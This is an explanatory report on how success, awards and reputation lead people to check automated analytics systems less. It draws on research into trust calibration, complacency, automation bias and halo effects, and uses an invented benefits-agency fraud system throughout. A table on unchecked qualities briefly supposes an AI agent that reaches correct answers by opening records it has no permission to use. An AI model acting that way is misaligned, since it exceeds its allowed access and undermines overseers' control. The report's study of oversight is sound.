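# How success and praise reduce oversight of automated analytics systems

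## What it means to oversee an automated analytics system

An automated analytics system is software that turns data into scores, flags, forecasts, recommendations or actions. Common uses include credit scoring, fraud detection and ranking job applicants. Some newer systems are AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out analytical work over many steps with little human direction. Organisations usually make people responsible for checking these systems. Researchers in psychology, organisational studies and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether those people check less after a system has done well or been praised, and whether they are right to.

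Not every automatic process needs this kind of checking. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between two kinds in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A payment system that refuses a type of card applies a rule the business set in advance, so a person made the decision. A lettings platform that weighs an applicant's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour reaches a conclusion about the applicant that nobody has reached before, and if it is wrong, only someone who looks at the case again will find out.

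### The layers of overseers

An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Few people do all of that. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, considers four situations in which a council might want human review: an officer corrects a model during training, a governance board or procurement team chooses which tools to use, another officer reviews outputs during service delivery, and a resident tells the council that an output is wrong. The resident is not an overseer, because checking the system isn't their job, but their complaint is evidence for the people whose job it is.

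In a large organisation the layers look roughly like this:

| Overseer | What normally reaches them | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or reviewer | Each output, and the case file behind it if they open it | The single decision |
| Manager | Totals: throughput, backlog, number of reversals | Staffing, targets, the review procedure |
| Auditor | A sample of past decisions | What management has to answer for |
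| Board | A periodic summary, and the case for buying or renewing | Whether the system stays in use |
| Regulator | A yearly report, plus complaints | Penalties and the rules themselves |

Only the operator routinely sees individual cases. Managers and boards work mostly from counts that people below them produce, so if reviewers stop opening case files, the board's figures show fewer problems rather than more. It therefore helps to define a system's track record as its past outcomes as observed by its overseers, which may differ from its true outcomes. Much of the difference comes from silent faults, which are errors that produce no visible sign of failure and pass the routine checks. For example, a fraudulent claim that a fraud system passes is archived like any other paid claim, whereas a claimant whose payment the system wrongly stops may complain.

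Having a person at every layer does not determine how much checking happens. Under UK law a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO says the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. In one of its examples, a human resources manager reviews attendance data after a clocking-in system flags an employee as late, then decides whether to issue a warning. *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator's discussion of recruitment tools, describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate on the basis of a low automated score. A person completes both processes, but only the human resources manager consults anything besides the system's output. This report uses "scrutiny" only for the checking that overseers actually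 do, measured by how often they examine outputs, how much evidence they consult and how many faults they catch.

### An invented example

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a fraud-scoring system that makes 10,000 decisions a month, each of which either releases a payment or holds it for investigation. In the first year, officers open the case file behind every decision before they sign it, and they reverse about 100 decisions a month. At the end of the year, the system wins a public award for faster payments and money saved. Nobody orders a change in procedure, and officers still sign every decision. But a year after the award, they open only about 2,000 case files a month and sign the remaining decisions based on the score alone. Reversals have fallen to about 20 a month.

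### Trust, reliance and calibration

The officers may have come to trust the system, but the facts given do not establish this, because signing is an action and trust is a feeling or belief. The standard account of the difference is Lee and See's (2004) research review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on what the system produces. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: information and experience form beliefs, beliefs support an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

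Whether people rely on a system often depends on circumstances as well as trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A benefits officer may doubt a system's score but sign anyway because four hundred cases are waiting. Anyone who wants to restore scrutiny needs to know whether the reliance comes from trust or from workload, since explaining the system's weaknesses will do little for an officer who already knows them and has no time.

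Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, which is relying on automation more than its capability warrants. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Reducing trust or increasing checking is therefore not always an improvement.

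A single level of trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and *specificity* for how far it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Suppose the agency's system is good at spotting forged payslips but poor at judging the irregular income of self-employed claimants. An overseer with one general opinion of the system, even one that is accurate on average, will trust it too much on self-employed claimants. An award encourages this kind of general opinion because it goes to the whole system.

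The basis of trust also matters. Lee and See distinguish three bases: *performance* (what the automation does and has done), *process* (whether its methods suit the situation), and *purpose* (whether people are using it as its designers intended). A run of good results is direct evidence of performance, and overseers may infer the other two from it. Reputation and gossip can also shape the trust of people who have never dealt with the system. In the example, the board has a summary and a trophy to go on, whereas the officers have two years of cases.

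### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants. Researchers have disagreed about what the term should cover, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. They also note that if complacency can only be inferred after something has gone wrong, its assumed effect has become part of its definition. The alternative used here is to compare how often the overseer checks with how often it would have been best to check. By this standard, a reviewer can be complacent for years without an accident, and one who rarely checks and misses something may still have checked often enough.

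The comparison requires someone to say what the best rate would have been, which depends on a failure rate the overseer does not know. It does, however, distinguish complacency from trust. Merritt and colleagues expect people who trust a system more to be more prone to complacency, other things being equal, but they point out that a heavy workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low.

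Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It concerns how an overseer decides, while complacency concerns how much the overseer checks. An officer who opens the file, finds a bank statement that contradicts the score and follows the score anyway has done the check but still shows automation bias. The two can also occur together, as when an officer signs a risky case on the score alone. Researchers typically studied them separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a single model of both, based on attention.

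### How scrutiny is measured

Researchers can watch overseers directly when they work in a control room. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced rail signallers for 90 minutes at a time in four British signalling centres. The signallers were supervising Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable and leaves people to step in when they judge it necessary. The researchers sorted what they saw into monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and "quiet time", and coded monitoring as active if the signaller sat up and passive if the signaller sat back. Activity differed clearly between signallers even when their workstations had very similar conditions, so the same system can receive quite different amounts of scrutiny depending on who is on shift. Posture is only a rough guide to attention, because a person can sit up straight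 and take nothing in.

Office software keeps better records of human review. The simplest measure is the share of outputs that a person examines. For the agency, this is the share of decisions for which an officer opened the file, rather than signed the decision, since every decision is signed. A more detailed measure covers which documents reviewers open, how long they keep them open, and whether they look further when more is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates hold steady, or that fail to rise as the work becomes more complex. Their measure of evidence-seeking is a new proposal. They warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may become less useful once people are judged by it. For example, an officer who knows that the agency counts opened files can open files without reading them.

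An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the stream of outputs and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and treat a missed one as direct evidence that judgement has slipped. The method depends on the planted errors resembling real ones, and an organisation cannot plant a type of silent fault that nobody has thought of.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reverse, is the cheapest figure to collect. The financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market, in its guidance *Data Subject Rights*, recommends that organisations analyse how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. Read alone, however, a low rate fits an accurate system and an inattentive reviewer equally well. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, and *c* the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers catch. If reviewers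 never reverse a correct decision, then

override rate = *e* × *c*

The agency's reversal rate fell from 1% to 0.2%. Engineers might have improved the system until only 0.2% of its decisions were wrong, with officers still catching every error (0.2% × 1). Or the system might still be wrong 1% of the time, with officers reading only one file in five and catching one error in five (1% × 0.2). The manager's screen shows 20 reversals a month in both cases, but in the second, another 80 wrong decisions get through.

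A second measurement can distinguish between these explanations. If the agency plants 50 wrong decisions and officers catch 10, then *c* is about 0.2 and the system's own error rate is about 1%. Mitchell and colleagues treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign of growing acquiescence rather than a better system. A fall is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine which has happened. High rates are also ambiguous, because officers who distrust a good system will reverse correct decisions.

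### When a good record justifies less checking

A good record is a reason to check less, because reviewers' time is limited. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that it may be rational to move attention away from a highly reliable aid. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises in its 2026 checklist on human intervention that oversight should be proportionate to risk and that lower-risk uses may justify lighter approaches. The ICO's test determines how the law classifies a decision. The ICO wants its criteria applied to every decision about a person and does not accept ad hoc spot-checks as meaningful involvement. An agency that reads one file in five may still be acting reasonably, so long as it treats the other four as automated decisions and provides the safeguards Shoosmiths describes, so that people can obtain human intervention,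 put their point of view and contest the result.

A good record can justify some reductions in checking but not others. To justify a reduction, the record has to come from checks that would have found the faults in question, and it has to concern the quality that will now go unchecked. An award for speed, for example, is no evidence about wrongly stopped payments. The system and its caseload also have to be much the same as when the record was made, and enough checking has to continue for someone to notice if they change.

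The size of the record matters more than people tend to expect. If auditors re-examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked). For this agency, that would be about 100 wrong decisions a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how a wrong decision affects a claimant.

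The agency's own reduction in review was unjustified for another reason. Few wrong decisions reached claimants in the first year partly because officers corrected the system 100 times a month, but the award credited only the system. When the officers stopped reading most of the files, they removed one cause of that good record.

Success can reduce scrutiny in several ways. People who form a good impression of one quality can judge other qualities more favourably, which psychologists call the halo effect. Praise can create trust before an overseer has any experience of the system, and a run of correct outputs can then make checking seem a poor use of time. Expectations can also affect what overseers notice when they do check. People miss more targets when targets are rare or when they expect them to be rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. After a few good years, organisations can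 shrink their review teams and make procedures less demanding.

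## How a good impression spreads to qualities nobody has checked

A board member who hears about the benefits agency's award may conclude that the system also treats claimants fairly, although the judges looked only at speed and savings. The classic evidence for this halo effect comes from studies of how people judge other people and companies. Tests on AI systems are newer, and their results are mixed.

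### Ratings that agree too closely

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect. He analysed army officers' ratings of their men, which gave separate marks for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities such as loyalty and dependability, and general value to the service (Thorndike, 1920). He then calculated the correlations between the marks. A correlation of 1 means that two marks rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.

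*Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook on selecting staff, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. That judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike found lower correlations for the next three raters he studied, whose ratings for physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

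Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". They look too high because physique has no obvious reason to track intelligence so closely, and random errors in the ratings should have weakened any real link. They look too even because intelligence should matter far more to leadership than to physique, yet in the judge's ratings of the 137 cadets it correlated almost equally with both. Eight judges also rated a group of men on general ability as an officer and on flying, a much more specialised skill, and the two ratings correlated at 0.67 on average. Thorndike thought raters formed an overall view of each man as rather good or rather inferior and let it influence every separate rating.

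### True halo and illusory halo

A simple model makes the explanation exact:

rating = true quality + *h* × general impression + noise

Here *h* is the weight that the rater's general impression carries in each separate rating, and noise is random error. Suppose that two qualities are completely unrelated, and that the general impression is independent of both. The two ratings then have only one thing in common, the term *h* × general impression. If the impression has a variance of 1, this shared term gives the ratings a covariance of *h*². With a variance of 1 for each quality and 0.5 for the noise, each rating has a variance of 1 + *h*² + 0.5. For *h* = 0.7:

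correlation = 0.49 / 1.99 ≈ 0.25

The rater has produced a correlation of 0.25 between two unrelated qualities. The model also explains the evenness that bothered Thorndike, because the impression adds the same *h*² to every pair of ratings. It does not explain the size of his figures as well. Halo alone would produce a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique only if *h* were about 1.25, which would mean that the general impression affected the ratings more than the quality being rated. Either that judge hardly distinguished between the qualities, or some of the correlation was real.

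Psychologists use the term true halo for the part of the correlation between ratings that exists because the qualities do go together in the people being rated. Illusory halo is the part that the rater's impression creates. The distinction goes back at least to 1939, when the psychologist W. V. Bingham published *Halo, Invalid and Valid*. Nobody can separate the two using the ratings alone. If *h* is zero and the true qualities correlate at 0.37, the model again gives ratings that correlate at about 0.25 (0.37 / 1.5), the same as for a rater whose impression created the whole correlation.

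A further complication is that people can rate those they like as better looking even when liking has not influenced the rating. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) illustrates this with two imaginary students judging other men. A football player likes hearty men and finds brawny men handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both students will give higher marks for looks to the men they like.

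Adding more raters helps only if their impressions differ. In the model, averaging the marks of ten raters who each form a separate impression reduces the spurious correlation from 0.25 to about 0.04. If all ten have the same impression, the correlation rises to about 0.32, because averaging removes the noise but not the impression. Public praise is a likely source of shared impressions. Ten board members who have read about the same award may agree closely on a system's fairness, but their agreement adds very little evidence.

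### Changing the impression and nothing else

To demonstrate illusory halo, an experimenter has to change the general impression while keeping the qualities the same. Nisbett and Wilson did this with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. They filmed him answering the same questions about his teaching in two interviews of about seven minutes each. He was warm in one interview, where he encouraged discussion and set assignments that he said students enjoyed. In the other he was cold, allowing little discussion and giving weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading.

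The researchers showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of the two tapes. They told the students they wanted to find out whether ratings based on a short interview resembled those of students who had taken a whole course. The students rated how much they would like the teacher on an eight-point scale, then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

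Students liked the same instructor much more in the warm tape, with an average rating of 5.48, than in the cold one, with 3.18. The tapes also changed their other ratings. Most students who saw the warm tape found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold tape found them irritating. Students who saw the warm tape were about evenly divided on his accent, but the great majority of those who saw the cold tape found it irritating.

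To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, the researchers played the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who gave almost identical ratings of his appearance and mannerisms for both versions. The original difference in those ratings is therefore hard to attribute to anything visible. The accent result is less secure, because these students could not hear him and he may have spoken a little differently in the two roles.

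The students did not notice that how much they liked the teacher had affected their other ratings. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether it had, most said no. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold tape said that all three had made them like him less, although the experiment had been arranged so that the influence ran the other way. Nisbett and Wilson allow that these students could have been partly right if the man's accent and manner really were unattractive, in which case the students who saw the warm tape were mistaken. Most students kept to their denials in the interviews afterwards, some heatedly. Asking reviewers whether a system's reputation has swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

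Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak and a strong form of the effect. In the weak form, when people know little about a likeable person's other qualities, they assume those are good too. In the strong form, the general impression changes their judgement of something they can examine for themselves, such as a face on a screen. Nisbett and Wilson took their results as evidence for the strong form. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) that is closer to reviewing outputs. Male students graded an essay more generously when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. The students could read the whole essay, so they did not need to guess at its quality.

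If a good impression only fills gaps in an overseer's knowledge, testing the unknown quality will correct it. If the impression also affects how the overseer reads test results, the organisation needs either to have someone read the results without knowing which system produced them or to set the pass mark in advance.

Impressions do not spread evenly to every quality, however. In the 1940s the psychologist Solomon Asch read people lists of adjectives describing an imaginary person, and found that replacing "warm" with "cold" changed much of the impression they formed. Kelley (1950) pointed out that the change did not extend to every trait, so a simple halo effect was not an adequate explanation. The model uses a single value of *h* for all qualities for simplicity. People have ideas about which qualities belong together, and a good impression probably spreads most to the qualities they associate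 with the one they have seen.

### When people know the result

Success can also change how people describe the process that led to it. Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, tested this in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975). He had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings from its financial data, then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their accuracy. When members later described how their group had worked, those told they had done well reported more cohesion, better communication, more motivation and more openness to change than those told they had done badly.

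Staw assigned the results at random, so the groups that received good news cannot have worked better on average. Their members had just taken part in the process, yet the news still affected how they described it. Staw was criticising a common kind of organisational research, in which investigators ask people in successful and unsuccessful groups how they work and treat differences in their answers as causes of success. His experiment showed that success, or even a false report of it, can produce such differences by itself.

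Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of management, extended the criticism to popular business books in *The Halo Effect* (2007). One of his examples is the network equipment maker Cisco. While its share price was climbing in the late 1990s, journalists admired its attention to customers and its skill in buying other companies. After the price collapsed, they wrote that the company had been arrogant towards customers and careless in its acquisitions, often in the same years. Rosenzweig argued that bestsellers such as *In Search of Excellence* and *Good to Great* relied heavily on such press coverage and on interviews with managers who knew how well their companies had done. People might attribute the strong cultures and fine leadership described in these books to any company that is making money.

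Well-run companies probably succeed more often, which is another example of true halo, so a person who knows nothing else about a company is right to judge how well it is run partly by its results. But someone who infers good leadership from high profits shouldn't then treat the leadership as independent evidence of why profits are high, because that counts the same fact twice.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake. If it asks its officers after the award how thorough their reviews are, their answers may be favourable partly because they know the system has won a prize. That knowledge would not bias the computer log of opened case files. A survey taken before the award would also help, because the officers would not yet have known the result.

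### From people to machines

People usually make an analytics system look good by quoting its score on a headline measure, such as the share of decisions it gets right. A high score is evidence about the quality it measures, but the halo effect would lead overseers to treat it as evidence that the system is also fair, secure and robust (able to keep working when conditions change), and that it stays within its instructions.

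A system can be highly accurate overall and still be unfair to one group, and even a carefully measured overall accuracy rate would not show this. Suppose the agency's system gets 9,900 of 10,000 decisions right, which makes it 99% accurate. If 1,000 of the decisions concern self-employed claimants, and 60 of the 100 errors fall on them, the error rate is 6% for self-employed claimants and about 0.4% for everyone else.

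In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided trustworthiness into three parts, which can be used to sort the qualities an overseer might be assuming. Ability is having the skills for a particular area, so someone can be an excellent analyst and a poor negotiator. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Of the three bases of trust in automation that Lee and See describe, performance corresponds roughly to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence.

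The division fits machines less neatly than people. A scoring system has no intentions, so a question about its benevolence has to become a question about whose interests its makers and owners designed it to serve. With that adjustment, the qualities can be set out as follows:

| Quality | Part of trustworthiness | How a system that is 99% accurate could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Ability | It misreads claims when the agency introduces a new form |
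| Security | Ability | A fraudster learns which answers produce a low risk score |
| Fairness | Integrity | Most of its errors fall on one group of claimants |
| Staying within instructions | Integrity | An AI agent reaches the right answer by opening records it has no permission to use |
| Serving the claimant's interests | Benevolence | Its makers tuned it to save money, and it holds doubtful payments for as long as the law allows |

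The headline figure is evidence only of ability, and only on cases like those in the test. An overseer needs some further reason to infer integrity or benevolence from it. Sometimes there is one. A supplier that tests accuracy carefully may also test security carefully, so a buyer who knows nothing else can reasonably expect the two to go together. This correlation would be true halo, and an organisation could measure its size by testing both qualities across a number of systems. Without such tests, the assumption that accurate systems are also secure is as untested as the officer's assumption that strong cadets are also clever.

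The weak form of the effect is enough to cause trouble here, because fairness and security are seldom visible in ordinary use. A good impression can persuade everyone that a fairness test is unnecessary, so unfairness can go unnoticed without anyone misreading a test result.

### Experiments with AI assistants

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this chain of inference. In July 2026 they recruited 270 American Reddit users and had each of them read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant offered either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. The researchers also varied whether the assistant's panel included a short explanation of its output. Participants then rated how many functions the assistant seemed to have, how intelligent and humanlike it seemed, and its ability, integrity and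 benevolence.

Showing three functions made people see the assistant as more multifunctional, with a standardised effect of 0.40. It did not reliably change any other rating. The estimated effects were 0.13 for intelligence, 0.11 for ability, 0.09 for integrity and 0.04 for benevolence, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of the six ratings, although about three-quarters of the people who received it noticed it.

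This counts against the idea that any display of capability makes people trust a system in every respect. It is weaker evidence against the halo effect, because the extra functions hardly changed how intelligent people thought the assistant was. Nisbett and Wilson made students like or dislike their instructor, then tested whether that impression spread. The Reddit experiment created no comparably strong impression. It also involved only a single encounter with a panel of prepared text, with no praise or record of success. A sample of 270 would detect an effect of 0.12 only about half the time, even before the correction, so small influences on trust remain possible.

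In the same data, people who saw the assistant as more multifunctional also saw it as more intelligent, with a coefficient of 0.60. Those who saw it as more intelligent rated it higher on ability (0.65), integrity (0.49) and benevolence (0.36). These figures would fit a causal chain in which adding functions makes an assistant seem intelligent, and seeming intelligent makes it seem honest and well-meaning, but correlations alone cannot establish that chain.

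The random assignment allows a rough check on the first step. If the display raised perceived multifunctionality by about 0.39, as the researchers' full model estimates, and each unit of that increase raised perceived intelligence by 0.60, then the display should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.23. The measured effect was 0.13. This suggests that the correlation overstates how much perceived multifunctionality influences perceived intelligence, but the check is not decisive because the uncertainty around 0.13 includes 0.23. Mao and colleagues collected all the ratings in one survey, and they acknowledge that a general evaluation they did not measure could have influenced several of them. People who liked the assistant may have rated it higher on everything. Ratings taken at the same time cannot show which judgement came first, whether one caused another, or whether the assistant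 actually had any of the qualities.

In a second experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked 240 people's beliefs about a simulated AI assistant as they used it to find grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

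Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. At the lower rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 90% accurate would start the grammar task with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who finished at 30%. These estimates matter because participants who believed the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

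Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as an error because they hold that a rational person would reset their beliefs for an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The participants knew they were using the same assistant, and nobody had told them that its accuracy in one task was no guide to its accuracy in another. Some carry-over would be sensible if real assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at others. The experiment shows that beliefs carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show how much carry-over would be too much.

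It is also unclear how much of the 3 points comes from experience with the previous task. Some people are more optimistic about automation and will give higher estimates before and after any task. The main analysis partly adjusts for lasting differences between people, but each person supplied only two transitions from one task to the next. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task would be a cleaner test, because the researchers controlled it. The paper is inconsistent about the result of this test. It reports that replacing people's beliefs with actual accuracy gave no significant effect, but also that actual accuracy predicted the next estimate when beliefs were left out.

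Bad impressions spread too. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and the effect was stronger than for people who saw a human do the same. After a public failure, an organisation may therefore check a sound system more than it needs to.

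Within each task, participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues corrected their estimates as they saw the AI succeed or fail, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for weighing evidence, would require. They were this slow even though they saw the right answer after every round, which an overseer in an office rarely does. If the agency moves its fraud system from forged payslips to the accounts of self-employed claimants, its officers may stay as confident in the system as they were before, and they will see few results that could correct that confidence unless someone re-examines the new cases.

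## What praise does before the overseer has any experience

A new officer joins the benefits agency a month after the award. She has never compared one of the fraud system's scores with a case file. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) draws on Lee and See to describe three ways people come to trust a machine. In the analytic way, they watch it work and deduce when it is reliable. In the analogical way, they put it in a category, using cues such as its brand, customer reviews or what colleagues say. In the affective way, they go by how it makes them feel. The new officer can't use the analytic way until she has seen some cases, so for now she can judge the system only by the award and her colleagues' opinions.

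Using such evidence is sensible when there is nothing better. The risk to oversight depends on how long her first expectation lasts once she starts seeing cases, and on whether it affects how many files she opens. Experimenters have learned much more about how long such expectations last than about how they affect checking.

### Advice from an expert or a novice

Psychologists call an adviser's advertised expertise its pedigree. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann tested its influence in 2007 with a simulated airport security task, which Spain describes. Participants screened luggage for contraband over 200 trials with an adviser's help. The researchers varied three things between groups: whether the adviser was a human or an automated system, whether they presented it as an expert or a novice, and whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the "expert" was no better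 than the "novice", so any difference in how participants treated the two came from the label.

Participants trusted advisers labelled as experts more than those labelled as novices. When the automated systems were 70% reliable, participants at first followed the expert system's advice more often than the novice system's. This difference faded as they learned how accurate the advice was, and by the end they were following the novice system more often. They judged the expert system more reliable than the novice one when both were actually 90% reliable, but less reliable when both were 70% reliable.

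Spain's explanation is that people expect an expert machine to be close to perfect, so they judge its mistakes more harshly than a novice's. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, notes that more recent research has produced evidence against it.

Accounts of the 2007 experiment also differ. In a later paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan writes that people with "novice" aids were probably more sensitive to easy errors (targets that the aid missed but they could see), because they expected too little of new technology. Her doctoral research, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), fits Spain's version better. She found that people followed "expert" automation significantly less than "expert" humans once the automation had made errors. They still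 said they trusted automation more than humans, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the change in their behaviour.

There is stronger evidence for the early advantage of a good reputation than for the later penalty. In a 2008 experiment by Mayer, which Spain also describes, participants read that an automated warehouse management system was likely to perform well, poorly or to an ordinary standard. Those who expected it to perform well relied on it more during the first session, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

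Pedigree seems to matter most when people cannot easily judge for themselves. In Spain's own experiment, 115 people looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images, helped by an aid he described as either an expert or a novice. The aid's expertise and displayed confidence both affected how far people trusted and followed it, particularly when the images were poor. People with the expert aid also raised more false alarms. When an officer judges whether a self-employed claimant's income is suspiciously irregular, the evidence is more like a poor image than a clear one.

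People may also rely on an expert label to save effort. Dijkstra (1999) gave participants three law cases, along with a lawyer's notes that always contained the right decision and an "expert" computer system that always gave the wrong one. According to Spain, participants relied too much on the computer, and those who relied on it put in less mental effort than those who used the notes. But Dijkstra did not test the same advice under a less impressive label, so the participants might have followed any computer just as readily.

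When a human adviser is also available, people may prefer a machine only if it has a much better reputation. *Who's the real expert here?* describes an experiment in which participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs. They favoured the human adviser unless the automated adviser had a far greater pedigree. An award could therefore matter most in an office where experienced staff used to make the final decisions.

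### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

Praise can also affect what people believe a system has done for their own work. Medical researchers separate the effect of a drug from the effect of a patient's expectations by giving some patients a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to study AI in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to help them do their best. No AI was involved, and everyone received puzzles of the same difficulty.

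The first experiment had 369 participants in three groups. The researchers told one group that an AI would read their physiological state from a webcam, and another that it would respond to their mistakes. They told the third group to expect no help. People given either description of the AI expected to do better, but error rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought they had the AI's help, but their error rates again did not differ significantly.

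Participants who expected to do better solved more puzzles. This is weak evidence that expectations improve performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do better. The comparison between descriptions is more informative. It showed a change in how people judged their work, but no reliable change in their performance.

High expectations can make people judge a disappointing product more harshly, much as in Spain's account of the luggage experiment. Kosch and colleagues describe a study in which Michalco and colleagues showed people positive, neutral or negative ratings of a game before they played it. Positive ratings led players to judge an enjoyable game more favorably and a dull one more harshly.

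In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) used another sham AI to test whether a bad report lowers expectations, just as praise can raise them. They analysed results from 64 people who had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers attached electrodes to each person's fingers and said that an AI would use the readings to adapt the task in half of the 400 trials. They told 31 people that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and risky, had made earlier users perform worse and had increased their stress.

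Both groups expected to do better with the AI. A further online study with 95 people also found that negative descriptions did not lower expectations. Participants in the laboratory performed slightly better when they believed the AI was active, whichever description they had read. Kloft and colleagues fitted a statistical model of decision-making to the answers and reaction times, and concluded that people gathered information faster in those trials. But Kosch and colleagues found no significant change in errors on the word puzzles. The tasks differ greatly, and the advantage in the raw letter scores was small enough that Kloft and colleagues call it only "descriptively" better.

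The electrodes may have made the system look impressive enough to outweigh a few discouraging sentences, and some people may have assumed that researchers would not test an AI that made things worse. Even so, the result suggests that overseers can start with a high opinion of AI that doesn't come from praise of the particular system. These experiments tested expectations and performance, but not how closely people check an AI's work, because neither sham AI gave them any output to check.

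### When reputation makes little difference

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, measured checking more directly. They asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between going on safari, where they could not call home, and a dull drive to another village to check that the robot had fed the cat. If it had not, they could arrange emergency help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. The cat died if the participant had chosen the safari on those days.

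The researchers also had some participants watch a demonstration of the robot's skills and some read reports of other people's experiences with it. Participants largely ignored this information, or it affected them only for a time. Their own experience mattered much more. As the robot kept feeding the cat successfully, their trust in it rose rapidly and they made fewer control calls.

This is the best test here of whether reputation affects scrutiny, because participants had to give something up each time they checked with a control call. The setting limits how far the results apply to an office, since the cat was imaginary and participants made decisions about a single robot with an easily understood job. An officer who reviews fraud scores may find out much less about whether each one was right, so she would depend more on what other people say.

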